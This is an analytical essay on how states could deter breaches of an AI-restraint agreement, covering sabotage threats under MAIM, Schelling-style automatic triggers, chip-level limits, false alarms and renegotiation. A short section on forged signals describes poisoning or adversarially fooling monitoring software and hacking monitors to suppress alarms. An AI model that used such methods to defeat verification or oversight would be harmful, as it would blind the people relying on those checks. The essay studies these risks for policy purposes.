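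The attacks would escalate in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to the bombing of data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. By starting with the least severe, a state can show that it is serious and give the other side a chance to back down. The main red line, or threshold for an attack, would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own.

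Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack, as it would under mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM can therefore work even if nobody knows who did the damage. Sabotage could also suit A better than a race, because it slows B down without A having to race too. If sabotage were reliable and cheap and carried no risk of war, A would use it willingly, and B would believe the threat even if it left nothing to chance.

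MIRI doubts that the threat would deter, mainly because the red line is unclear. In nuclear deterrence, as Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the line is a nuclear attack, which nobody is likely to miss. AI research is automated gradually, so a state could approach full automation without taking any single step that justified an attack. A model built to write better software is also likely to be better at AI research, and its developers often cannot predict what it will be able to do or how much later improvements will add. A foreign intelligence service would know even less. By the time fully automated research had clearly begun, it might be too late to respond.

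MAIM's defenders want to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but this is circular. A state that needs inspections to see whether its rival has crossed the line cannot credibly threaten to punish the crossing until it has them. MIRI suggests that the state might have to threaten targets that are easier to find, such as ones unconnected with dangerous AI, which would be close to blackmail.

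Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Courts also apply vague words such as "reasonable" every day. Repeated talks could make a vague line clearer, and a rival would learn from the first small acts of sabotage that it had gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja also think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

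The comparison with the power grid is not very close. Everyone would notice a nationwide blackout, even if the threshold for retaliation is vague, but with AI the two sides may disagree about whether anything has happened. MIRI would solve this by drawing the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors could check that line, which would resemble the limit in a restraint agreement.

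### How reliable sabotage would have to be

MIRI's other main objection is that sabotage may only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers whose training run is corrupted can go back to an earlier saved version. MIRI's essay also describes strategy exercises about an AI race that its author has seen, in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly.

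In Schelling's formula, the smallest chance of punishment that deters is 1/(1 + X), where X is B's loss from punishment relative to its gain from cheating. If sabotage merely destroys the secret project, B ends up roughly where it would have been if it had complied, so X is close to zero and B will cheat unless sabotage is almost certain to succeed. Even if the wasted money raises X to 0.1, the chance of success has to exceed 91 per cent. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, made the same point when they observed that giving up an AI programme leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to an attack.

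A could increase X by threatening to damage more than the project, for example B's other data centres or its power stations. A much lower chance would then be enough to deter B. But the threat would be closer to war, and A might not want to carry it out, so it would have the credibility problem that sabotage seemed to avoid.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even against a state determined to continue. Such a state would have to spend money and effort on protection, which would slow its research. If it refused inspections and kept fortifying its data centres after several warnings, its rivals would also be surer of its intentions. Both effects would benefit A, though the threat would have slowed the breach rather than deterred it.

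### From sabotage to war

Better defences could make the ladder of attacks more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* considers what would happen if developers used AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own security. Cyberattacks and covert sabotage might stop working, which would leave missiles as the only threat. If A then wrongly believed that B was training its most advanced model in a particular data centre, A might fire on the building to keep its threat credible, and so risk a nuclear war.

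In the earlier monitoring example, A would be wrong about six times in ten if it attacked after every alarm. It would have reason to look for more evidence first, but would also know that its time to respond was running out. A missile strike on a data centre can't be undone, whereas two countries that begin a race by mistake may have months to stop.

AI may also make nuclear forces less stable. *Against racing to AGI* describes how it could help a country find its rival's submarines and missile launchers. If the rival believed this was possible, even mistakenly, it could decide to keep its weapons ready for immediate launch and take ambiguous warnings more seriously. An accusation of cheating on AI would then reach officers who already feared a surprise attack.

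Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a country would start a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not end the rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. But states that feared a rival's growing power have started preventive wars before, and the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

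Researchers disagree about how likely a preventive attack would be. Patell and Guest report that views range from those of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who think it quite likely, to those of researchers at RAND, who think it unlikely. Patell and Guest add that a rival may accept the risk of nuclear war if it believes that AI can give another country lasting dominance and that its own survival is at stake, whether or not AI can really provide such dominance.

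MAIM's defenders accept much of this but blame the race for superintelligence, not their proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that without agreed warnings and inspections, frightened states would attack earlier and with less information. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leading AI projects or stealing their models. They also compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, but this offers limited reassurance because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

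*Against racing to AGI* does not conclude whether a race or a policy of deterrence carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. A and B face a different comparison because they already have an agreement and inspectors. A standing threat of sabotage could make those inspections harder to obtain. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose a country to attack. B may refuse to declare its data centres if A could use the list to choose targets. Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes and leaves out this danger, so monitoring could be a greater burden than the model assumes.

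A could lower the risk of an attack by convincing B that it would not use a lead in AI to threaten B's survival. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might make such a promise believable. A president who broke a public commitment would face consequences, but they might seem minor compared with the prospect of permanent dominance. A later president might also want different things, or power might change what the same president wants. Patell and Guest still think that partial reassurance could be enough. A rival that is unsure whether AI will bring such dominance, and whether the United States would use it for conquest, needs less persuading not to start a war.

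## Partly automatic triggers

A's leaders cannot measure or adjust the chance that leaks, legislators and companies will push their country into a race. They could try to set a chance themselves with an automatic trigger, a rule agreed in advance that loosens the limits on AI development after an alarm unless someone intervenes. If A's leaders could not stop the loosening, B would gain nothing by working out what they would prefer after a breach.

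### The box with the roulette wheel

Schelling's ideal version is a small black box containing a roulette wheel and a device that would certainly provoke a general war. The wheel spins once a day, and the Soviet Union knows the exact chance that a spin will set off the device. The owner starts the box and shows the Soviets that it will run until they meet certain demands, and that nobody can switch it off before then. The owner never has to claim that they would willingly choose war.

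Schelling suggested in a footnote that this may be less dangerous than a threat the owner can withdraw, although it sounds more so. The more automatic the device, the less reason the other side has to prolong the risk by holding out to test the owner's nerve. Suppose the box has a 1 per cent chance of going off each day. If the Soviets know that nobody can stop it and give in after five days, the total risk is about 5 per cent. If the box has an off switch, they may wait for the owner to use it, and if they wait 60 days, the total risk is about 45 per cent.

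Schelling also imagined a cruder version, in which a European country demands that Soviet troops leave Hungary and sends one missile a day over the Soviet Union. Each carries a nuclear weapon that explodes at a random point unless the Soviets shoot it down. Nobody can predict what each missile will hit or whether a general war will follow. But the country has to choose every morning whether to send another, so the Soviets can hope it will lose its nerve.

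A working trigger needs several parts:

- an input signal, such as a satellite image or an inspector's report
- a rule about which signals count and what follows from them
- a random draw, a delay, or both, between the signal and the action
- the action itself
- a way to stop the process, and an agreed list of who may use it

The roulette box's owner starts it by hand to make the Soviets do something, so it needs no alarm. A trigger meant to deter has to stay off while both sides comply and start only after a breach, so it depends on a signal. A false signal can start it by mistake.

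### Perimeter and the officer in the bunker

The Soviet Union designed something close to Schelling's box, a system called Perimeter or "Dead Hand". Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe how it was supposed to work, drawing partly on interviews with former Soviet officers:

1. The Soviet military would switch the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors for light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure would look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
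3. If they found one, the system would check whether it was still in contact with the General Staff.
4. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system would pass the authority to launch to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. Those officers could send up rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

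Perimeter's machinery supplied the signal, the rule and the delay, but a person still had to take the last step. The system automatically bypassed everyone above that person in the chain of command. An American planner who knew about it could not have been sure what a junior officer would do after learning of a nuclear explosion and hearing nothing from Moscow. Any element of chance came from the officer's decision, since the system had no built-in randomizer.

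Former officials have given conflicting accounts of Perimeter. Some said the Soviet Union investigated the idea, and perhaps developed it, but never put it into service. Others said the system was active but were unclear about how much of it was automatic.

The Soviet government also kept it secret from the United States, which makes no sense for a threat. According to former officers, it was meant to influence Soviet leaders. A leader who fears losing every missile in a surprise attack has a reason to launch at the first ambiguous warning. If retaliation will follow even after the leader's death, the leader can more safely wait for better evidence. An AI trigger could have a similar calming effect. If A's president knows that the limits will loosen automatically unless inspectors clear up an alarm, the president has less reason to order a race in the first week.

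Horowitz and colleagues expect that states that doubt their ability to retaliate after a first strike will be the most willing to accept the dangers of automation. In a restraint agreement, the country that is slower to restart its AI programme might be keener on a trigger for the same reason.

### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

A legal rule can also be automatic. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States, Russia and China, to limit its nuclear programme. In Resolution 2231 the United Nations Security Council endorsed the deal and provided for lifting its sanctions. If Iran broke the deal, Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to bring the sanctions back, so the drafters used a different procedure, which became known as the snapback. Any participating state could notify the Council of what it believed was significant non-performance. The old sanctions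 would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep the relief in place (UN News, 2025). Because a veto could only block that vote, it could not stop the sanctions from returning.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. Their power to do so was due to expire on 18 October. The United Nations' meeting record, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, shows that on 19 September four members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

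Russia and China then proposed a six-month extension, which failed a week later by the same vote, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The Western governments hold that the sanctions came back into force on the evening of 27 September.

The sanctions returned without a further decision once the 30 days had run out, but the three European governments had chosen to send the notice. They also bargained during the countdown, offering to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with nuclear inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the inspectors in Cairo on 9 September. France still objected that it did not know where 450 kilograms of enriched uranium were.

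The threat of a snapback had not kept Iran within the deal. France said Iran had exceeded every limit in it. China's delegate blamed the United States, which had left the deal in 2018 and put so much economic pressure on Iran that it lost the promised benefits. If that is right, the snapback had become a weak penalty because Iran had already lost much of what the snapback would take away.

Iran and its supporters did not accept the result either. The British delegate said the process required only a notification. Russia answered that the three European governments had skipped the agreement's dispute procedure and had violated the agreement themselves. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," its delegate said after the second vote. In Russia's view, Resolution 2231 simply expired on 18 October. Iran's foreign minister called the revived sanctions null and void.

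The dispute continued into 2026. On 10 September, Massoud (2026) reported in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* that the two countries were resisting an attempt to revive the body that oversees the sanctions. A week later they vetoed an American proposal to let a panel of experts go on monitoring the sanctions (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning on paper, but they could block the experts' mandate because it needed a new vote.

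A restraint agreement could use the same reversal to prevent the United States or China from vetoing the consequences of its own breach. But the reversal would not make A's threat credible if A would rather accept B's lead than race, which is the case where the threat needs to leave something to chance. Governments that wanted the sanctions back started the snapback by sending a notice. If A does not want a race, it can choose not to send one, and B can predict this. The notice therefore has to come from someone else, such as inspectors who must report every alarm they cannot explain.

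### Does an automatic threat frighten people more?

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) uses survey experiments because there is no historical record of governments responding to an openly automatic nuclear threat. Its theory follows Schelling's. A leader may be unwilling to start a nuclear war, but a computer program will launch whenever its conditions are met, unless someone has programmed it to account for the consequences or can override it.

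The respondents read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. In the first version, President Vladimir Putin publicly warns NATO not to attack Russian forces in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft, but doesn't explicitly mention nuclear weapons. In the second, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack.

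This explicit threat came in two forms: either people kept control of the launch, or an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected a NATO attack. In both forms, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated form, they also confirmed that the system was on.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. In September 2023 they recruited 800 members of the British public, each of whom read the vague warning and then one form of the explicit threat. In February 2024 they repeated it with about 1,060 people and milder wording, which no longer said that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They removed this line because a real system might have an override. In October 2024 they used the milder wording with 117 members of the British parliament (MPs),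 who read both forms in random order.

In the first study, the share of participants who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked its forces rose from 35 per cent after the vague warning to 56 per cent after an explicit threat, and support for attacking fell from 54 to 45 per cent. MPs also took the explicit threats more seriously than the vague one, though the differences were mostly smaller.

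The effect of automation was less consistent. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control.

| Sample | Expected chance of a launch if NATO attacks | Support for attacking | Expected chance of a launch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2023 | 12 points higher | lower | 13 points higher |
| Public, 2024 | higher | no significant difference | higher |
| MPs, 2024 | no significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | lower | no significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

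In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated system strongly opposed an attack, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. In the second, the difference in support was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support an attack when the threat was automated, even though they thought a launch was hardly any more likely.

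Schwartz and Horowitz offer two possible explanations for the MPs' answers. Because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer, MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down to a machine. Neither explanation requires the threat to be more credible in the usual sense.

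The estimates of accidents are a problem for the theory. By the reasoning behind the false-alarm formula, a threat's deterrent effect depends on how much riskier it is to breach than to comply. In the first study, automation raised the expected chance of a launch about as much when NATO held back as when it attacked, so this difference in risk did not grow. Among MPs, the difference was about 12 points for the threat under human control and 11 for the automated one. Opposition to an attack still increased in both studies, perhaps because people reacted to how frightening the whole situation was. Automation might not add any deterrence against a government that compared the two risks more coldly.

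Explicit threats also had drawbacks for the country making them. In the first study, they made the public see Russia as more threatening. They also made people more willing to increase defence spending significantly and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. Making the explicit threat automatic did not significantly add to these reactions. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend that any country adopt such a system, and they warn that the possible advantage may tempt some countries to try.

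The results may not apply to AI, for several reasons. A nuclear launch could kill large numbers of people within an hour, whereas nobody would die on the day a computing limit lapsed. Films have taught people to fear machines that start nuclear wars, and people have no comparable image of a training limit. The Russian threat protected a conquest, while an AI trigger would apply to both countries under an agreement they had both signed. The respondents were individuals answering questions about an imaginary crisis, not a Chinese or American leadership with months to prepare. The scenario also gave them proof that the system was on, which a real government might never get.

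### A trigger for AI restraint

An important difference is that Perimeter could have led to a launch within an hour, while a rule on AI can only remove a prohibition on developing it. Somebody then has to decide to go ahead. In A, that would probably be the companies, some of which would want to race even if the president did not.

One possible design starts from the limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run that Scher and colleagues proposed. The design's numbers are only for illustration.

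| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Signal | Inspectors report an alarm that they have failed to explain within 30 days |
| Rule | The agreement publishes the criteria, which are the same for both countries |
| Draw | Once a month, with a one-in-five chance that the limit loosens by one stage |
| Action | The limit rises to 10²⁵ operations, then to 10²⁶, and then disappears |
| Stop | The draws end when inspectors explain the alarm, and neither government can end them alone |

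Like Schelling's series of trip wires, the stages increase the danger as the dispute goes on. If each draw is independent, the chances are as follows.

| Monthly draws without an explanation | Chance that the limit has loosened at all | Chance that it has gone completely |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 1% |
| 6 | 74% | 10% |
| 12 | 93% | 44% |

If the suspicious building is a metalworks, B can let the inspectors in during the first month and avoid the draws. If it is a secret data centre, B cannot end the draws without revealing the breach. The same false alarm is therefore much less dangerous to a country that can explain it. This advantage disappears if B has an innocent reason to keep inspectors out, such as the building being on a missile base. Inspectors might then have to settle for checking its power supply and cooling equipment from outside.

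In the altered version of Gan's game, if A catches half of all breaches in time, A needs an alarm to lead to a race at least 45 per cent of the time. A year of the trigger's draws comes close, with a 44 per cent chance of a race, assuming that a race always follows once the limit has gone.

But A may not have a year, since after two years the response window in Gan's model shrinks to less than six months. To reach about the same chance in six months, each monthly draw would need a two-in-five chance of loosening the limit. An innocent country that took three draws to explain an alarm would then have a 6 per cent risk of losing the limit completely, instead of 1 per cent. A trigger slow enough to allow careful inspections early in a pause may be too slow to deter later.

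The draw itself is easy to set up. Each government could submit a sealed number from 0 to 99. They would then open the numbers, add them and keep the last two digits, and the limit would loosen if the result was below 20. As long as one government chose its number at random and kept it secret, the other could not influence the result. A government that refused to open its number would have to accept the looser limit, because otherwise it could cancel any draw it expected to lose.

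A's own law poses a harder problem, because A's president could keep the companies under a national limit even after the international one has ended. If B expects this, the trigger won't make it any more afraid of a race. A would need a law that ends the national limit when the international one ends, and B would have to believe that A's legislature would not repeal that law in an emergency.

### How fast the limits could come off

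Engineers can build a computing limit into the chips instead of leaving it only in law. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a proposed technology that could do this. Each AI chip would carry an additional processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case, that could prove what the chip had computed or block certain computations. Countries that distrusted each other could design the technology together, or each supply half of the protection.

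In what Aarne and Petrie call a verification-based agreement, the chips only provide proof. A country that discovers a breach can immediately use its own chips without restriction. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves block forbidden work, such as training a model above a certain size without safety checks. No country can leave suddenly, because it cannot change the rules on its own.

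One basic design for rules governing AI chips requires every major power to approve a change by signing it cryptographically. Each version of the rules expires after a set period, such as three months. If the powers cannot agree on a new version, a majority of them can extend the old one. If they don't, the chips lock down. Without the option to extend, one government could force concessions from all the others by withholding its signature.

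To work as a trigger, the design would have to loosen the limits on the chips instead of locking them down. If an alarm remained unexplained when the rules expired, a random draw would decide whether the chips moved to the next looser limit. Both countries would have to sign these looser limits before the agreement began. Otherwise country A would need country B's signature to release its chips after catching B in a breach, and B could refuse.

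Aarne and Petrie also discuss a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. This would reassure users that nobody could later add abusive restrictions. The serious disadvantage for a trigger is that a limit loosened after a false alarm could never be tightened again.

Their model of stability shows why speed matters. It gives mutual restraint a value of 1 and winning a race a value of 1.5, while losing is worth nothing, like a catastrophe. If a race has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, cheating pays only if

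1.5 × 0.9 × (the cheater's chance of winning) > 1

The cheater's chance of winning therefore has to be above 74 per cent. If the other side can respond almost immediately, that chance stays close to 50 per cent. Under a ruleset, B might find a flaw that frees its own chips while A's remain restricted for weeks or months, which would give B a longer lead. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable.

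This conclusion assumes that the other side, A, races as soon as it discovers the breach. As in Tan's model, a country has no reason to wait if it gains nothing by coming second. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing has some value, A may prefer to wait, and B's chance of winning could be far above 50 per cent even if A's chips are free from the first day. The trigger is supposed to make A race, as the model assumes it will.

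An immediate response also carries a risk. Like Forethought, Aarne and Petrie worry that the collapse of an agreement could start a very sudden race, in this case because both countries' chips would already be unrestricted. If the limits on the chips themselves lapsed in stages, the race would start more slowly, but A would also respond more slowly if B had already found a way around its own restrictions.

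Such limits would not affect older or hidden chips. A government could also claim to have lost some of its chips while secretly running them under outdated rules.

### Forged and biased signals

An automatic rule gives people a reason to fake its input. An AI company in A that wanted to end the limits could try to trigger a false alarm about B, and so could a third country that hoped to benefit from a quarrel. Heaters in an empty warehouse might be enough to mislead a satellite. If software interpreted the images, an attacker could feed it data designed to cause a false detection, or corrupt its training data. Horowitz and colleagues noted in 2019 that no complete defence against such manipulation was known.

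Hacking is another danger. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which officers, officials and academics played a tense crisis. Some players had a secret way into the opponent's nuclear command system, and many of them used it. In an AI agreement, B might break into A's monitoring system to suppress an alarm, which is probably more useful to a cheater than setting off a false one.

The signals can be wrong even if nobody forges them. In the late Cold War the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed a computer program called VRYAN to compare American and Soviet strength and warn when the Soviet Union would have to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to report information that fitted their leaders' belief that the United States was seeking the ability to win a nuclear war. The program's output then seemed to confirm that belief. During a NATO exercise in 1983, the Soviet Union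 reportedly put some forces on higher alert, fearing that a real attack was beginning. An AI trigger that relied on reports from A's intelligence agencies could go wrong in the same way, and with monthly draws, a biased report would have consequences that no official had to defend.

Requiring two independent signals would help with both problems. Suppose two monitoring systems each catch 60 per cent of breaches in time and each raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of review periods. Both would catch the same breach in time in only 36 per cent of cases, but both would raise a false alarm in only 0.25 per cent of periods. If a race would hurt B nine times as much as cheating would help it, the smallest chance of a race per alarm that deters B rises from 18 to 28 per cent, but the risk of an unwarranted race over ten periods falls from about 9 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The benefit depends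 on the two systems making different mistakes. A metalworks uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat, so it could set off false alarms in both an electricity monitor and a thermal camera.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In May 2010 automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, but the market soon recovered. A mistaken lapse of AI limits would be harder to reverse. The two countries could restore the old limit, but a company that had trained a more capable model in the meantime would still have it, and spies might have copied it. The first stage of a lapse should therefore permit little that is dangerous, and it should begin only after there has been time to investigate.

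Another protection is a person who can stop the process. The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who received an alert of five American missiles, at the warning system's highest confidence level, on 26 September 1983. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at about even, but told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

Not everyone in Petrov's position would do the same. People who have come to trust an automated system often follow it against their own judgment, which is called automation bias. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence crews in the Iraq War shot down two friendly aircraft. They had the final decision about firing but believed the system. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that an alert should describe what the sensors measured. Petrov's screen displayed "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had only detected a flash. An AI alarm could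 likewise report 40 megawatts of unexplained heat without using the word "breach".

If A's president can halt the draws, B will expect that to happen whether the alarm is true or false, which seems to bring back the problem the trigger was meant to solve. The problem is smaller if the person who can halt them cares only about whether the alarm is true. Petrov had to decide only whether the missiles were real, not whether nuclear war was a good idea. A panel of technical experts from several countries could have the same narrow task. Stopping false alarms would not weaken the threat, because the trigger would still go off after real breaches and B would have nothing to fear from it if it complied. But the panel's members would know what their answer might lead to, and both governments could put pressure on them to find the evidence inconclusive.

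### A rule that the target does not know or believe

Perimeter could have deterred only people who knew about it. An AI trigger would avoid this problem if the rule were written into a published agreement, but the people running a secret project might still underestimate the trigger.

It is easier to tell a rival that a response is automated than to make the rival believe it. In the game of Chicken, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, as long as the other driver sees it. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation is software, and its effects are hard to demonstrate before a crisis. A country that automates its response but cannot prove it is like a driver who has torn out the wheel but has no way to show the other driver that he can no longer steer.

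AI chips may be easier to inspect than a nuclear command system. A could use the hardware that Aarne and Petrie describe to prove to B which version of the rules its chips were running, including the looser limits that would apply after an alarm. B could also test randomly chosen chips. These checks would show that the limits can lapse, but not that A's companies would then race or that A's president has no other way to restrain them.

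A might also lose confidence in the trigger. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people lost faith in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing each make mistakes. A single false alarm that removed a stage of both countries' limits could convince A's leaders that the trigger was a bad idea. They would need B's agreement to switch it off, but B would probably give it.

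## Whether the two sides would call the gamble off

Neither government can stop the trigger's draws alone, but the two can agree to change the rule and suspend them. After an alarm, both would want to, because in the altered version of Gan's game restored restraint is worth 2.5 to each country and a race only 0.1. If B expects the draws to be suspended, it has little to fear from discovery. B gets 3.2 if A misses the breach, and 2.5 if A finds it and they return to the old terms. If A catches half of breaches, B averages 2.85 by cheating, compared with 2.5 for complying.

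An ordinary threat fails when the threatener alone would rather not carry it out. Here neither side can back out alone, but the two can still agree to call the gamble off, a problem game theorists call renegotiation. Gan does not solve this problem, and the model assumes that nobody can stop a programme once it is advancing.

### How two players talk themselves out of a threat

The economist Debraj Ray (2006) gives a short example in his lecture notes *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. Two players play the game below twice. The names of the moves are only labels.

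| | Generous | Moderate | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generous** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Moderate** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Hostile** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players plan to be generous in the first round. If both comply, they will be moderate in the second round, and if either cheats, both will be hostile. A player who cheats by being moderate in the first round gains 1 (5 instead of 4) but then loses 2 in the second (1 instead of 3). The threat is credible in the usual sense, because a player who expects hostility gets 1 by being hostile too and 0 otherwise.

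But suppose they can talk between the rounds. After one side cheats, both would still rather have 3 points than 1, so they agree to be moderate. Each can foresee this in the first round, when cheating would earn 8 points in total (5 + 3) and complying only 7 (4 + 3). So neither is generous, and each ends up with 6 points instead of 7.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, and Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently proposed the same test of whether a threat would survive such talks. Farrell and Maskin call a plan weakly renegotiation-proof if it meets two conditions. First, no player can ever gain by departing from it alone, whatever has happened before. Second, the plan never prescribes a future that both players like less than one it prescribes after a different course of events. The plan in the example fails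 the second condition, because both players prefer what follows compliance to what follows cheating.

The test is weak because it compares a plan's possible futures only with each other. A plan to race whatever happens passes because it contains only one future. Farrell and Maskin's stronger version also rules out a plan if both players would rather switch to another weakly renegotiation-proof plan, but in some games no plan passes this version.

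Fudenberg and Koh sustain pacing with a rule that both firms race forever after any departure. This rule fails even the weak test in most of their middle region. Both firms are better off pacing there, so they would both rather overlook a small departure soon after it happens.

### What a lottery changes

If A threatens a race that is certain to follow, cancelling it gains each country C − R, which is 2.5 − 0.1 = 2.4. If the race follows only with probability π and restraint resumes otherwise, each country expects πR + (1 − π)C from the gamble. Cancelling it then gains

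C − [πR + (1 − π)C] = π(C − R)

With π at 0.45, the gain from cancelling the gamble is about 1.1. The gamble survives only if agreeing to cancel it would harm at least one of the governments by more than that. A president might face humiliation at home for forgiving B, or need the legislature to repeal a law. A loss of 1.1 is large in this game, where survival without any strategic control is worth 1. Leaving the outcome to chance more than halves the obstacle needed to keep the threat in place, but some obstacle is still necessary.

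The formula applies to a false alarm, after which two innocent countries either go on as before or race. After a real breach, B keeps its secret project if the draw does not start a race. B then expects 1.8 from the gamble and A expects 0.4. Returning to the old terms would gain B 0.7 and A 2.1, so A, the victim, has more reason to cancel than B, the cheater. Even if B refused to give up its project, A would gain 0.2 by cancelling, since it would rather wait than run a 45 per cent risk of a race.

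If A catches half of breaches, B will comply only if discovery leaves it with 1.8 or less. That is 0.7 below what B gets from restored restraint, so B would gain at least 0.7 by cancelling any penalty strong enough to deter it, whether a fine or a lottery. A's gain from cancelling has no such minimum. A penalty will therefore last only if A does not want to cancel it or the two governments cannot cancel it.

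A lottery also weakens the motive to call it off only until the result is known. In the staged trigger, a year of monthly draws has a 44 per cent chance of removing the whole limit, so cancelling at the start gains each country about 1.1. If two of the three stages have gone, six more draws have a 74 per cent chance of removing the last one, so cancelling then gains 1.8. Once the limit has gone, restoring it gains the full 2.4. Two governments that let the draws go ahead in January might therefore stop them in June, and if the limit had gone by then, they could still agree to ignore the result.

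A race might continue anyway because neither side can see whether the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show in *Racing to Ruin* that if firms in a dangerous race observe each other imperfectly, the game becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will give up first. The same could happen if an unlucky draw also sent the inspectors home. That would make the threat harder to cancel, but it would also make it harder to stop a race that began by mistake.

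### Risks that the governments cannot cancel

The uncontrolled risks that Schelling described are harder to negotiate away than a lottery that two governments designed. Two presidents can suspend a lottery by signing an agreement. But if the chance of a race comes from others, such as A's senators and companies, an agreement lowers that chance without removing it, because the senators have already seen a photograph of a secret data centre and the companies have already spent a month preparing.

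Agreement can also reduce the risks Schelling described. He wrote that neither side in a limited war can altogether dispel the risk of general war, but that the enemy can reduce it by withdrawing or settling. This helps A make B stop, but it weakens deterrence. If all the risk ends as soon as B dismantles its data centre, B can cheat, wait for an alarm and then give in, which returns B to 2.5.

To deter B, some of the risk has to continue after B has given in. With Gan's payoffs, if half of breaches are caught, a 29 per cent chance of a race would have to remain. A government would find it very hard to keep the gamble going against a country that had just let inspectors in. A political scandal can continue after B gives in without anyone's consent, but nobody can set its chance of causing a race at 29 per cent.

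A fast draw is another way to prevent cancellation. If the draw takes place within an hour of an alarm and the limits on the chips loosen automatically, the governments have no time to negotiate first. The 30-day countdown to the sanctions on Iran left time to bargain, but the European governments preferred the sanctions to giving Iran further relief without new concessions. A and B would both prefer to avoid a race, so if they had 30 days, they would probably agree to cancel the draw.

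### An emergency stop for false alarms

If the suspected data centre is really a metalworks, inspectors would also discover this during those 30 days. A draw that nobody can stop is most harmful after a false alarm, because the countries then risk a race for no reason.

Under Gan's payoffs, investigating alarms before holding a draw makes an unwarranted race much less likely. Suppose again that monitors catch half of breaches and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of review periods. If every alarm triggers an immediate draw, π has to be about 0.49, and two innocent countries face a 22 per cent chance of an unwarranted race over ten periods. If inspectors first have time to clear nine out of ten false alarms, that chance falls to about 2 per cent.

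Inspectors can make the opposite mistake and clear a real breach. If they did so 30 per cent of the time, π would have to rise to about 0.65, but the risk to innocent countries over ten periods would still be only about 3 per cent. An honest panel that can stop the draws is therefore worth having even if it is often wrong. Deterrence fails only if the panel clears more than about 54 per cent of the real breaches that monitors have caught, because even a guaranteed race in the remaining cases would then not be enough to deter a breach.

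The governments are a greater danger to the threat than an incompetent panel. After a real breach, both gain if the panel finds that the alarm was false, so neither has a reason to defend the true finding. If the two governments appoint the panel, pay for it and can amend its rules overnight, they can use its power to stop false alarms to stop real ones too.

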